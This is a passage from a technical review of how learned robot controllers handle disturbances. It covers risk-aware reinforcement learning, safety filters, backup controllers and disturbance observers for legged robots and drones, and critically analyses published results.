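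The violation counts are also unreliable. Cesareo and colleagues say their table of excessive roll angles covers 200 episodes, but it lists between 1,122 and 4,096 episodes with violations for each method. The highest count equals the number of simulated drones that trained in parallel, so the table may cover a different number of episodes than stated. The argument that scaling removes recovery torque follows from the formula and doesn't depend on these counts.

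### Training for the worst runs

A team can avoid untrained limits by training a more cautious policy in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, the total reward in a run, so many good runs can hide a few falls. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average of the worst runs only. For a return $R$ and a chosen share $\alpha$ of worst runs, which is unrelated to the scale factor above, it is

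$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\eta - \frac{\max(\eta - R,\, 0)}{\alpha}\right].$$

Suppose a fast policy earns 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 2 and 0 in ten runs, while a careful one earns 6 every time. The fast policy has the higher average, 6.8 against 6. But at $\alpha = 0.2$, the fast policy's CVaR is the average of its two worst runs, which is 1, while the careful policy's is still 6. A smaller $\alpha$ limits the average to rarer, worse outcomes, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average.

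In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained walking policies to maximise the average return while keeping CVaR above a minimum. The minimum rose as the policy improved, so that the constraint kept affecting training. They trained policies at five risk levels ($\alpha$ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) and an ordinary policy for comparison. They trained all of these on flat ground with sensor noise and varied joint gains, then tested each in eight unfamiliar simulated environments.

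| Best policy | Environments |
|---|---|
| Most cautious ($\alpha = 0.05$) | Drifting velocity readings; joint commands delayed by 0.05 s; rough ground; pushes every 5 s |
| Moderately cautious ($\alpha = 0.25$) | Changed friction; readings randomly replaced by old ones |
| Ordinary | A wider range of joint gains; a slope of 20 degrees |

With drifting readings or delayed commands, the most cautious policy earned nearly twice as much reward as the ordinary one, both on average and in the worst runs. The ordinary policy did best in two other conditions, the one involving joint gains and the one with a steep slope. Zeng and Dixit say this is because those conditions were closest to training. That is plausible for the joint gains but less so for the slope, since all the policies had trained on flat ground.

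They also tested three policies on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped. Each cell gives the success rate and the reward per second.

| Ground | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100%, 1.05 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55%, 0.95 | 70%, 1.32 | 30%, 1.18 |
| Artificial grass over hidden cones | 85%, 1.01 | 60%, 1.14 | 55%, 1.09 |

On the ramp, the most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb in 30 percent of attempts, while the ordinary policy tended to lose its balance. The success rates are approximate, since Zeng and Dixit report running 15 trials for each combination, which can't produce rates such as 55 or 85 percent.

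### Choosing the risk level while the robot walks

Since the best risk level depends on conditions the robot can't measure directly, Zeng and Dixit let it try several policies. They use a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. After each short episode, the program calculates a score for every policy $k$:

$$U_k = \hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat v_k \ln(3/\delta)}{N_k}} + \frac{3B\ln(3/\delta)}{N_k}$$

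Here $\hat\mu_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the mean and variance of the policy's returns so far, $N_k$ is the number of times the robot has tried it, $B$ is the range of possible returns, and $\delta$ is a small probability that shrinks over time. The last two terms favour policies with few trials. The robot runs the policy with the highest score, so it explores at first and later settles on a good choice.

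In seven hardware trials on each kind of ground, the method settled on the ordinary policy on the flat floor and on $\alpha = 0.25$ on the ramp, within about two minutes. On grass, $\alpha = 0.05$ had the highest success rate, but the method rejected it and chose the other two policies almost equally often, because it maximises the training reward, which depends on speed as well as staying upright. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the method can miss safer policies with low rewards.

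Two minutes is far too long to prevent a fall, and while exploring, the robot has to run policies that may make it fall. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same. Bandit selection therefore suits lasting changes, such as a new floor surface. After a sudden alarm, it would make more sense to select a cautious policy immediately and let the bandit refine the choice later, with a large penalty for falls. That combination would need its own tests. A robot in service would also need another way to calculate its reward, because the laboratory tests used motion capture to measure the robot's velocity.

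### Policies that use their own uncertainty

A policy can also learn to become cautious by itself if it receives an estimate of its uncertainty as an input. Brunner, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that maps the ground ahead with depth cameras. They trained it in three stages:

1. A teacher policy learns to walk in simulation with access to the true terrain.
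2. A student policy learns to copy the teacher from noisy sensor data. It also learns to reconstruct the terrain and to estimate how wrong its reconstruction may be.
3. The student continues to train by trial and error with this uncertainty as an input, on ground that includes obstacles it cannot cross.

The third stage is necessary because the teacher always has accurate terrain information and walks confidently, so the student can't learn from it how to behave when the terrain is unknown. In simulation, the student became cautious only after this stage. A version with an explicit uncertainty estimate began to avoid a noisy region at lower noise levels than a version without one. It slowed down, took smaller steps or stepped backwards.

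Brunner and colleagues placed a real ANYmal robot on a box whose edges hid the ground below, and it did not step off when commanded to walk forwards. When they taped over its front camera, it stayed in place until the side cameras had seen the ground ahead. They give no success rates for these demonstrations. The estimate covers only uncertainty about the terrain, so a weak motor or a hidden load might not make the robot more careful. Stopping can also leave the robot stuck, because it has not learned to turn and look.

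More recent work uses uncertainty in other parts of the system, such as the planner. The quadruped in *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) predicts where its feet will land for a given terrain and speed command, and its planner avoids paths where that prediction is uncertain. This restricts the tasks given to the walking policy but doesn't change the policy itself.

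*GUARD* (November 2026), a study of robot hands, turns an anomaly score into a reward. Movements that lead to familiar states receive a higher reward, and a separate reward for completing the task keeps the robot from just staying in familiar states. A robot may have to pass through a slightly unfamiliar state to finish its task or return to safety. Choosing the least anomalous action at each moment could prevent this, so the system avoids doing so.

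### Releasing the limit

If the same threshold is used to apply and release a limit, a score near that threshold can switch the limit on and off repeatedly. If the score's noise is independent from step to step and centred on the threshold, the score crosses the threshold on about half of all steps, or about 25 times a second at 50 Hz. Each switch changes the robot's behaviour and may disturb it further. The arm in *RC-NF* (2026) returns control to its policy once the anomaly score falls below the threshold, which could cause such switching if the score stayed near the threshold.

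The usual solution is hysteresis, which means applying the limit above an upper threshold and releasing it only below a lower one. This may not be enough with a noisy score. If the thresholds are three standard deviations apart and the score averages midway between them, noise still switches the limit on or off about once every 15 steps. Requiring the score to stay below the lower threshold for 25 consecutive steps (half a second) practically eliminates false releases. Once the average score has fallen to 2.5 standard deviations below the lower threshold, the limit ends after about 0.54 seconds.

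A minimum dwell time, during which the system may not switch again, adds further protection. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a dwell time that is too short allows frequent switching and can cause instability, while one that is too long makes the system slow to respond. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition for choosing it. Suppose that, under any one controller, a deviation can grow to at most $\kappa$ times its initial size and then shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at each step. The dwell time $\tau$, in steps, should satisfy

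$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

For $\kappa = 3$ and $\rho = 0.95$, this gives a minimum dwell time of 22 steps, or 0.44 seconds at 50 Hz. With a dwell time of 10 steps, a deviation could grow by 80 percent from one switch to the next, even though each controller is stable by itself. The condition assumes that every controller still stabilises the robot, which may no longer be true under an unknown disturbance.

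*Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems* (2026), which is about networks rather than robots, combines two thresholds with a dwell time and releases protection only when two separate warning signals have both fallen. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) proposes smoothing, hysteresis and a minimum commitment for a planner that keeps switching between a short, risky route and a long, safe one. On a robot, the dwell time should delay releasing a limit but never delay reimposing it, because a new disturbance can begin immediately after the release. With this exception, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, because it requires a minimum time in both modes.

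The limit also changes the score that the monitor uses to decide when to release it. If the monitor halves the driving force of the wheeled robot with the hidden load, the residual falls from 2 standard deviations to 1, although the load is still there. The monitor may then release the limit, detect the load again at full force and repeat the cycle. With a slowed arm, by contrast, the limit can cause unfamiliar observations that keep the score high after the original disturbance has gone.

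To avoid both problems, engineers can set the release threshold using nominal runs recorded with the limit switched on. They should also require a short test movement, such as a gentle acceleration, before releasing the limit. The monitor has to predict motion from the limited action the motors received. If it used the policy's original action, the reduced motion caused by the limit would look like a weak motor.

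The limit should then relax gradually. Raising a scale factor from 0.5 to 1 by 0.005 per step takes two seconds at 50 Hz, and a new alarm can stop the increase at any point. If the alarm returns several times within a few minutes, the limit should stay in place until somebody has inspected the robot.

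## Safety filters and backup controllers

A speed or torque limit applies to every action, even safe ones, whereas a safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes it only if it would take the robot outside a set of safe states. The filter then makes the smallest change that keeps the robot within that set. If no small change is enough, or the policy's actions no longer make sense, a backup controller can take over completely. Both methods rely on a prediction of what the robot can still do, and a disturbance can make that prediction wrong.

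### The margin and the smallest correction

Suppose a wheeled robot drives straight towards a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $b$. It needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so if the wall is $x$ metres away, its margin is

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The safe states are those in which $h$ is zero or more. Distance alone would be a poor measure of safety, because a robot parked 30 cm from the wall is safe, but one moving toward it at 1.5 m/s is not, since braking at 3 m/s² takes 37.5 cm.

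A filter could do nothing until the margin reaches zero and then brake at full strength. A control barrier function gives a smoother response. It is a margin that the filter allows to shrink only in proportion to its size:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

With $\gamma = 2$ per second, a margin of 1 m may shrink by at most 2 m/s and a margin of 0.1 m by at most 0.2 m/s, so the margin can approach zero but never cross it. For the robot and the wall, this condition becomes an upper limit on the acceleration $u$:

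$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The table shows what happens at 1.5 m/s if the policy asks to speed up by 1 m/s².

| Distance to wall | Margin | Highest permitted acceleration | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.625 m | +3.5 m/s² | +1 m/s², unchanged |
| 1 m | 0.625 m | −0.5 m/s² | −0.5 m/s², gentle braking |
| 0.375 m | 0 | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s², full braking |

A robot with several motors can usually satisfy the condition in many ways, so the filter picks the action $a'$ closest to the policy's action $a_\pi$:

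$$a' = \arg\min_{a}\; \lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s, a) \ge -\gamma h(s)$$

CALOS solves a problem of this kind when it redirects a drone's torque.

Writing a good margin by hand becomes difficult once the robot has to steer between obstacles. Engineers can then compute a value function, which gives the closest the robot will ever come to an obstacle if its commands are the best possible and the disturbances are the worst possible:

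$$V(s) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\; \min_{d(\cdot)}\; \min_{\tau}\; \ell(s_\tau)$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and is negative inside an obstacle. If $V$ is positive, some sequence of commands avoids a collision under any disturbances within the assumed bound. The standard method for computing $V$, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, works backwards from the collision states over a grid of all states. With 100 grid points per state variable, three variables need a million points and twelve need $10^{24}$, so filters of this type use a much simplified model of the robot.

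### How a disturbance widens the margin

If a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 1.5 m/s², it needs 0.75 m to stop. A filter that still assumes 3 m/s² calculates a positive margin until the robot is 0.375 m from the wall. If braking starts only when the margin reaches zero, the robot hits the wall at about 1.06 m/s.

The filter can allow for this with a bound $\bar d$ on the braking that the robot may have lost, and with the time $t_d$ that the monitor needs to detect the loss:

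$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2(b - \bar d)} - v\,t_d$$

A detection delay of 0.2 seconds adds 0.3 m, which brings the total to 1.05 m, nearly three times the original distance. If the robot had only 0.375 m of free space, it could drive no faster than about 0.8 m/s.

The robot must already have the extra 0.3 m when it starts to slip, because the filter cannot recover space the robot has used. A gentle braking test on each new floor can reveal the slipping before the robot is close to anything.

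However, a larger bound increases the stopping distance the filter must allow for. With $\bar d = 2$ m/s², the robot needs 1.125 m to stop, and with 2.5 m/s² it needs 2.25 m, before any allowance for delay. A filter that always assumed the larger value would slow the robot near every shelf and doorway, even on a dry floor. It makes more sense to estimate the bound while the robot is running.

### One Filter to Deploy Them All

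Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, built a filter of this type for four-legged robots that move among obstacles. It adjusts only the forward speed $v$ and turning rate $w$ that a planner sends to the walking controller, so it does not need to know how that controller moves the legs. It models the whole robot as a simple car with a position and a heading:

$$\dot p_x = v\cos\theta + d_x, \qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\theta + d_y, \qquad \dot\theta = w + d_\theta$$

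The three $d$ terms account for differences between a legged robot's motion and a car's, whether they come from a slippery floor, a payload or a walking controller that follows its commands poorly.

The filter estimates the disturbance bound from recent states and commands:

1. It takes the robot's position and heading 2 seconds ago and calculates where the commands since then should have brought it.
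2. It subtracts this prediction from the measured position and heading and divides by 2 seconds. If the robot should have moved 3.0 m but moved 2.4 m, the disturbance is 0.3 m/s.
3. It collects these estimates over the last 2 seconds and keeps the middle 80 percent, so that outliers don't inflate the bound.
4. It sets the bound at the size of their mean plus two standard deviations. With a mean of 0.3 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the bound is 0.4 m/s.

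This is a dynamics residual calculated over 2 seconds instead of one control step. The filter keeps separate bounds for position and heading.

A neural network estimates the value function, because the exact calculation is too slow to repeat as the robot meets new obstacles. To train it, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 random layouts with one to ten round obstacles and gave each layout a random disturbance bound, up to 1 meter per second in position and 2 radians per second in heading. They calculated the exact value function for each layout on a grid of 600,000 cells. The network learned to predict these values from the robot's state, the disturbance bound and 100 distances measured by lidar, a laser scanner. It also learned the slope of the value function, which the filter needs to choose a correction.

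Generating the data took 35 minutes and training took about eight hours on one graphics card. Neither step involved a walking controller or a simulation of a legged robot, so the same network can work with different controllers without retraining.

The network sometimes overestimates the margin. Lin and colleagues measured its errors on 10 million points from a separate set of 100 layouts and used conformal prediction to choose a correction. Subtracting 0.49 m from the network's estimate leaves it too high in at most 1 percent of cases, and subtracting 0.99 m reduces that limit to 0.1 percent. The guarantee covers those 100 layouts but may fail in a narrow corridor, which none of them resembles.

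The filter intervenes when the corrected margin reaches zero. It then searches for the speed and turning rate closest to the planner's command while keeping the margin from shrinking under the worst disturbance within the bound. If no command can do this, the filter returns the one with the smallest violation it can find, and no longer guarantees safety.

### Results on the Go1

All the tests used the Unitree Go1 robot, in simulation and on hardware. Lin and colleagues combined two walking controllers, a learned policy called Walk-These-Ways and Unitree's own model-based controller, with planners, some of which avoided obstacles. They also tested ABS-Agile, a learned policy that walks and avoids obstacles by itself.

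ABS-Agile comes from Agile But Safe (ABS), an earlier system by He and colleagues. ABS trains a fast policy, a recovery policy that follows speed commands as quickly as possible, and a value network that decides when to switch to recovery. The value network predicts outcomes under that particular fast policy, so engineers have to retrain the network whenever they change the policy. ABS also cannot measure unmodelled disturbances such as slipping.

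In simulation, the robot had to cross 10 m of floor with four random obstacles. The payload and floor friction were near the limits of the ranges used to train the learned policies. The table gives success rates over 100 runs.

| Controller | No filter | ABS | Filter without disturbance estimate | Filter without the 0.49 m correction | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS-Agile | 75% | 80% | 40% | 81% | 91% |
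| Walk-These-Ways, planner avoids obstacles | 72% | – | 78% | 90% | 100% |
| Walk-These-Ways, planner ignores obstacles | 20% | – | 21% | 45% | 91% |

Without its disturbance estimate, the filter made ABS-Agile perform much worse than it did with no filter. Collisions rose from 25 to 35 percent of runs, and in another 25 percent the robot failed to arrive within a minute. The same filter still cut ABS-Agile's success rate from 89 to 51 percent with normal friction and no payload, so the unusual payloads and floors were not the main cause. The car model evidently described this robot poorly even in normal operation, which made the filter's corrections harmful.

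Lin and colleagues tested the real robot on a course of walls and round obstacles, then repeated the tests with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. Each cell gives the number of successes in ten runs.

| Controller | Normal floor, no filter | Normal floor, filter | Oily floor, no filter | Oily floor, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS-Agile | 9 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Walk-These-Ways, planner avoids obstacles | 5 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
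| Walk-These-Ways, planner ignores obstacles | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Unitree controller, planner avoids obstacles | 5 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Unitree controller, planner ignores obstacles | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

ABS's own recovery system succeeded in nine runs on the normal floor but only two on the oily one, because it intervened too late. With the new filter, the robot succeeded in 40 of 50 runs on the oily floor, compared with 2 without it. This is the strongest evidence in these tests that a measured disturbance bound helps with a real physical disturbance. Nine of the filter's ten failed runs ended in a collision.

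The filter slowed the robot. On the normal floor, ABS-Agile averaged 1.67 m/s without the filter and 0.94 m/s with it, and the filter was active 64 percent of the time. Some of the benefit may come from moving slowly, and Lin and colleagues did not test the unfiltered controllers with a fixed lower speed limit.

Two further comparisons in simulation suggest that moving slowly is not enough to ensure success. When Lin and colleagues made ABS intervene earlier, its average speed fell from 2.03 to 1.47 m/s and its success rate fell from 80 to 67 percent. They also tested a simpler filter, a control barrier function that used the distance to the obstacles as its margin and the same disturbance estimate as the full filter. With the simpler filter, the robot averaged 0.43 m/s and succeeded in 74 percent of runs, compared with 0.97 m/s and 100 percent for the full filter, even though the simpler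 filter was given the exact positions of the obstacles. Distance alone does not account for how sharply the robot can turn, so this filter sometimes required corrections that the robot could not make.

In cluttered indoor spaces, the full filter was so conservative that the robot could stall. Lin and colleagues had to drop the 0.49 m correction there and discard all lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The theory also assumes that obstacles stand still, although the real robot avoided a box that somebody put in its path.

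The filter protects the robot from collisions but does not model balance. Preventing a humanoid from falling requires a margin based on tilt and foot position, and these additional variables make the grid calculation much harder.

### Learning the disturbance level on a drone

The bound in Lin and colleagues' filter describes the disturbance over the last few seconds. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) instead predict the disturbance over the next few steps. They flew a small Crazyflie drone through an artificial canyon in their laboratory. As the canyon narrows, air from the propellers bounces off the walls and pushes the drone more strongly.

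During the flight, a simple regression model learns to predict the mean and standard deviation of the coming disturbance from recent states, actions and disturbances. The safety check considers disturbances within three standard deviations of the predicted mean. It permits an action only if every position the drone could reach in the next few steps is clear of the walls and the drone could still return from there to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional feedback controller replaces the action.

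In the canyon, this check permitted 63.1 percent of the policy's actions on average, compared with 24.99 percent when the check always assumed worst-case disturbances. Each version made five flights. The policy was still learning, so permitting more of its actions gave it more to learn from.

That share does not measure safety by itself, since a filter that permitted every action would score 100 percent. Hadjiloizou and colleagues give no crash counts for the two versions. The flights were very slow, with the target moving 5 cm at a time at intervals of at least ten seconds. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. The method suits disturbances that follow a pattern, such as air reflected from a wall, but Hadjiloizou and colleagues say it does not natively handle a sudden push by a person.

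### Switching to a backup controller

A filter starts from the policy's actions, which are of little use if the policy has become erratic. The usual alternative is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the machine. In this architecture, a decision module chooses between a capable controller that nobody can fully verify and a simpler one that engineers have verified.

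The decision module needs the set of states from which the backup controller can recover. It lets the capable controller act only while every state the robot could reach before the next check is in that set. A larger disturbance bound makes more states reachable and shrinks the set from which the backup can recover.

A monitor for unfamiliar conditions can also trigger the switch from a learned controller to a safe one. *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly between points more than 25 m apart in a cave. The learned controller, FlowMPPI, samples 1,024 possible command sequences from a learned distribution, simulates each one and averages the sequences, giving the best ones the most weight. The safe controller plans a complete path through obstacle-free space and then follows it.

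The monitor compresses the drone's surroundings into a short code and estimates how probable that code would have been in training. If the probability is too low, the safe controller takes over. Ward and colleagues trained the learned controller in one cave and tested it in another, using two pairs of caves. One pair was small and artificial, and the other was large and based on scans of real tunnels. The table gives success rates and mean completion times for 100 flights in each unfamiliar cave. Plain MPPI is a version of the learned controller that samples from an ordinary bell curve instead of a learned distribution.

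| Controller | Small unfamiliar cave | Large unfamiliar cave |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 71%, 28.2 s | 76%, 38.4 s |
| Safe controller | 94%, 60.3 s | 86%, 133.5 s |
| Combined, with monitor | 92%, 51.2 s | 84%, 50.5 s |
| Plain MPPI | 93%, 37.1 s | 78%, 40.5 s |

In the large cave, the combined controller came within two percentage points of the safe controller's success rate and took well under half as long. Its lead over the learned controller there was only eight flights in 100, which could be chance. Its lead of 21 flights in the small cave is much less likely to be chance.

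But in the small cave, plain MPPI succeeded slightly more often than the combined controller and was 14 seconds faster. Dropping the learned distribution would have solved the problem there without a monitor or a backup.

Only the shape of the caves was new to the learned controller. The drone had the same mass and motors in every test and always flew in still air, so the safe controller's model stayed correct. The safe controller also had a map of the cave to plan with. The results support switching to the safe controller when the surroundings look unfamiliar, but they don't show whether it could handle a heavier drone, a damaged propeller or a gust of wind.

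### When the backup is out of its depth

Many physical faults affect every controller on the robot. A weak ankle motor limits the backup's torque as much as the policy's, and a delayed sensor gives both old readings. Lin and colleagues' filter also sends its corrections through a walking controller, so they can't help if that controller can no longer keep the robot upright.

A conventional, model-based backup may be easier to verify than a learned policy but less robust. Lin and colleagues tested a model-based controller that planned foot forces and avoided obstacles at the same time. On a simulated floor with a slippery patch, it collided with a wall or fell in all 30 runs. The controller was weak even on a normal floor, where it got stuck between the walls in all 30 runs. An engineer who had verified its equations might still have chosen it as a backup.

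The team should therefore run the backup by itself under every disturbance on the monitor's list, starting from the kinds of states in which it would take over. If the backup does worse than the policy under one of these disturbances, an alarm for that disturbance should trigger a different response. Starting states matter because a backup rarely takes over when the robot is in an easy situation. Ward and colleagues found that their combined controller did slightly worse than the safe controller alone, and they suggest that one reason is that it often switched close to obstacles or in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre.

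### Switching too late

A falling humanoid must switch to its backup controller early. The 35 kg robot with 60 N·m of corrective torque can recover only while $\theta + \dot\theta\,T$, its tilt plus an allowance for how fast it is tipping, stays below 12.5 degrees. If nothing corrects the fall, this sum grows by a factor of $e^{t/T}$ over a time $t$, so the robot has to detect the disturbance while the sum is still well below 12.5 degrees.

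| Time until the backup acts | Highest value of the sum when that time starts |
|---|---|
| 0.06 s (switching only) | 10.1° |
| 0.20 s | 6.2° |
| 0.46 s (detection and switching) | 2.5° |

A nudge that sets the upright robot moving at only 0.12 m/s already brings the sum to 2.5 degrees. If detection takes the full 0.4 seconds, the monitor would have to treat every such nudge as a possible fall, causing constant false alarms. Detecting disturbances faster gives the robot more margin than lowering the threshold does.

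Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an estimated disturbance bound can also rise too late. Suppose a robot with no previous error suddenly starts to slide at a steady 0.4 m/s. By their formula, the bound is about 0.03 m/s after half a second, 0.14 m/s after one second and 0.38 m/s after two seconds, by which time a robot moving at 1.5 m/s has covered 3 m.

A team could connect the filter to a fast detector instead of shortening the window, which would let in more noise. When the detector raises an alarm, the filter would immediately switch to a large preset bound, then lower it as the slower estimate becomes reliable. However, every false alarm would make the robot brake or turn away.

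### Needless stops

The simplest backup cuts the power or applies the brakes. In a factory or on a railway, a robot that does this too often disrupts the operations around it. On 15 September 2026, the Japanese company Hitachi announced a guardrail for AI-controlled machines that is designed to avoid such stops, Mynavi News reported.

During design, the system organises a machine's specifications into a graph of its parts and functions, which engineers use to analyse hazards and derive safety constraints. During operation, a guardrail uses a control barrier function to check each command from the AI against limits on stopping margin, speed, acceleration and distance to obstacles. If a command breaks a limit, the guardrail makes the smallest correction needed. A separate safety device stops the machine if correction is not enough.

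In Hitachi's simulation of an automated vehicle system that shares its space with people and other machines, the guardrail reduced excessive stops by 89 percent compared with a conventional emergency stop. Mynavi News does not define "excessive" or give collision figures, so it is unclear whether the guardrail avoided stops by correcting commands well or by missing dangers.

Hitachi's last layer works for a vehicle because a parked vehicle stays still without control. A walking robot has no such state mid-stride. If its motors lose power, its legs fold, and if its joints lock, it topples. Even with full control, it may need several steps to stop. In the pendulum model, a humanoid moving at 1 m/s has to place a foot about 29 cm ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest.

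A drone has to produce thrust equal to its weight to stay in the air. If it cuts its motors 5 m above the ground, it lands one second later at almost 10 m/s. Hovering is the closest it can come to standing still, but this requires working motors and a reliable position estimate, and the disturbance may have compromised either. To stop from 5 m/s within 2.2 m, the drone has to tilt by about 30 degrees and produce 15 percent more thrust than its weight, which may be impossible with an unexpected payload.

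For these robots, the last layer has to be another controller, such as one that takes braking steps, lowers the body to the ground or descends under power. An independent device that can only cut the power suits the rare cases where losing power does less harm than continuing to move, as with REK's robot on its crane.

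## Estimating the disturbance and compensating for it

Speed limits, safety filters and backup controllers protect a robot by restricting what it does. If the robot can estimate the disturbance, it may be able to cancel the effect and continue its task. For example, a drone with an unexpected load can produce more thrust. But the same motors also steer and brake the drone, so compensating for the load leaves less control authority for steering and braking.

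### Three ways to use an estimate

The most direct design adds a correction to the motor command:

1. A disturbance observer, such as the momentum observer that detects collisions, estimates the unexplained torque $\hat\tau_d$ at each joint.
2. The policy chooses target joint angles $q_{\text{target}}$ as usual.
3. The inner controller converts the targets into torques and subtracts the estimate:

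$$\tau = K_p(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q - \hat\tau_d$$

If a load applies a torque of −5 N·m to the knee, the inner controller adds 5 N·m, and the policy needs no information about the load. The inner controller also runs faster than the policy, so it can adjust the correction between policy outputs.

A second design gives the estimate to the policy as an extra input. The policy can then adjust the robot's whole body in response, for example by leaning away from a heavy bag. The policy has to be trained with this input to learn how to use it.

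In the third design, as on the TOCABI humanoid, a network infers the hidden conditions from recent movements without explicitly estimating force. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a quadruped this way and called the method Rapid Motor Adaptation. In simulation, the policy received eight numbers that summarised friction, payload and other hidden properties. A second network then learned to infer those numbers from the last half second of states and actions. On the real robot, this network updated its estimates ten times a second.

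For drones, *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) combined learning with a classical correction. A network trained on 12 minutes of flight data learned aerodynamic patterns common to all winds. In flight, the controller adjusted only the coefficients that mix these patterns, and the drone flew accurately in winds of up to 12.1 m/s.

A summary like the eight numbers in Rapid Motor Adaptation has no physical units, so an engineer can't subtract it from a motor's torque limit to find how much torque is left, as they could with an explicit estimate of the disturbance torque.

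### RL2AC: adding torque to a finished policy

Lyu, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *RL2AC*, built a compensator that does not have to run while the policy trains. It adds one term to the inner controller's torque:

$$\tau = K_p(a - q) - K_d\,\dot q + \hat K_u\,(a - q_r)$$

Here $a$ is the policy's target angle and $q_r$ is the angle that a network predicts the joint would reach without the disturbance. The compensator adjusts the gain $\hat K_u$ based on the measured torques and how far the joints are from $q_r$. It does this 1,000 times a second, while the policy acts 50 times a second.

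The policy was trained with payloads of at most 2 kg on a simulated Unitree A1, a quadruped that weighs about 12 kg. With the compensator, the simulated robot walked under a 19 kg load. On simulated stairs, the compensator raised the load at which the robot failed from 11 kg to 14 kg. When the real robot was commanded to walk at 0.2 m/s, the compensator raised its average speed from 0.040 to 0.127 m/s, because the added torque helped it overcome friction.

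RL2AC acts mainly on standing legs. In a swinging leg, the joint follows its target closely, so the gain multiplies only a small difference. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025) controls standing and swinging legs separately.

Tuning is a less obvious problem. Lyu, Lang and colleagues changed one weight in the update rule between tests, from 1.2 to as much as 25, but nobody can retune the weight in advance for a disturbance they didn't foresee. Lyu, Lang and colleagues also warn that a badly designed correction can increase the mismatch it is meant to remove.

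### PACE: training with the observer switched on

In *PACE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise the add-on design because it changes the dynamics after the policy has learned them. Their observer runs from the start of training, so the policy learns on a robot whose disturbances are already partly corrected. PACE combines all three designs by adding the observer's disturbance estimate to the torque, giving it to the policy, and inferring 18 hidden numbers from the last 40 observations.

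The observer treats payloads, weak motors, pushes and modelling errors as one extra torque at each joint. Like the momentum observer, it doesn't require measuring acceleration, and its estimate lags by $1/L$, where $L$ is the gain. Han and colleagues set $L$ to 1 per second, so the lag is one second. When they trained a version that calculated the disturbance from reconstructed accelerations, the real robot quickly fell.

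Foot forces change too fast for this observer to track, so a separate program estimates them from joint and inertial measurements, and the observer subtracts them. Subtracting them may hide part of a payload, because a weight on the robot's back reaches the leg joints mainly through the feet, which press harder on the ground. Han and colleagues tested how well the robot walked under load, not how accurately the observer measured the load.

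PACE's policy was trained on flat ground with at most 3 kg of added mass and tested on the Lite3, an 11.6 kg quadruped. The table compares PACE with an ordinary learned policy (the baseline), with HIMLOCO, a policy that infers conditions from the robot's responses, and with a version of PACE that only corrects the torque.

| Test | Baseline | HIMLOCO | Torque only | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed error in 11 simulated conditions | 0.377 m/s | 0.198 m/s | 0.241 m/s | 0.162 m/s |
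| Recovery after a simulated 80 N push | 204 ms | 300 ms | 144 ms | 72 ms |
| Heaviest load on the real robot | 7.5 kg | – | 11 kg | 11.5 kg |
| Real 16 cm step down | 0 of 5 | – | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real large rocks | 0 of 5 | – | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

PACE's average error was 57 percent below the baseline's but only 18 percent below HIMLOCO's. HIMLOCO also beat the torque-only version in 10 of the 11 conditions, so correcting the torque improved accuracy less than using a good policy that infers conditions from history. Han and colleagues did not run HIMLOCO on the real robot, so the large hardware gains are relative to the weaker baseline. Giving the estimate to the policy seemed to hurt performance slightly on the rocks, although the results differed by only one run.

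The comparison also leaves out RL2AC. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (Jia, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares it in simulation with PhyFilter, a related observer that corrects torque during both training and use. RL2AC's speed error grew with the payload, while PhyFilter's stayed within 0.2 m/s for payloads up to 60 percent of the robot's weight. The policy trained with PhyFilter could also cross real terrain with the correction switched off, so part of the benefit came from training, as with the CALOS drone.

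### ADAPT: a humanoid that receives the estimate as an input

*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses only the second design, on a Unitree G1 humanoid. A momentum observer estimates six forces and torques on the body and one torque at each of 29 joints. The program divides each joint's estimate by that joint's torque limit, so a value of 0.5 means the disturbance is half the torque the motor can produce.

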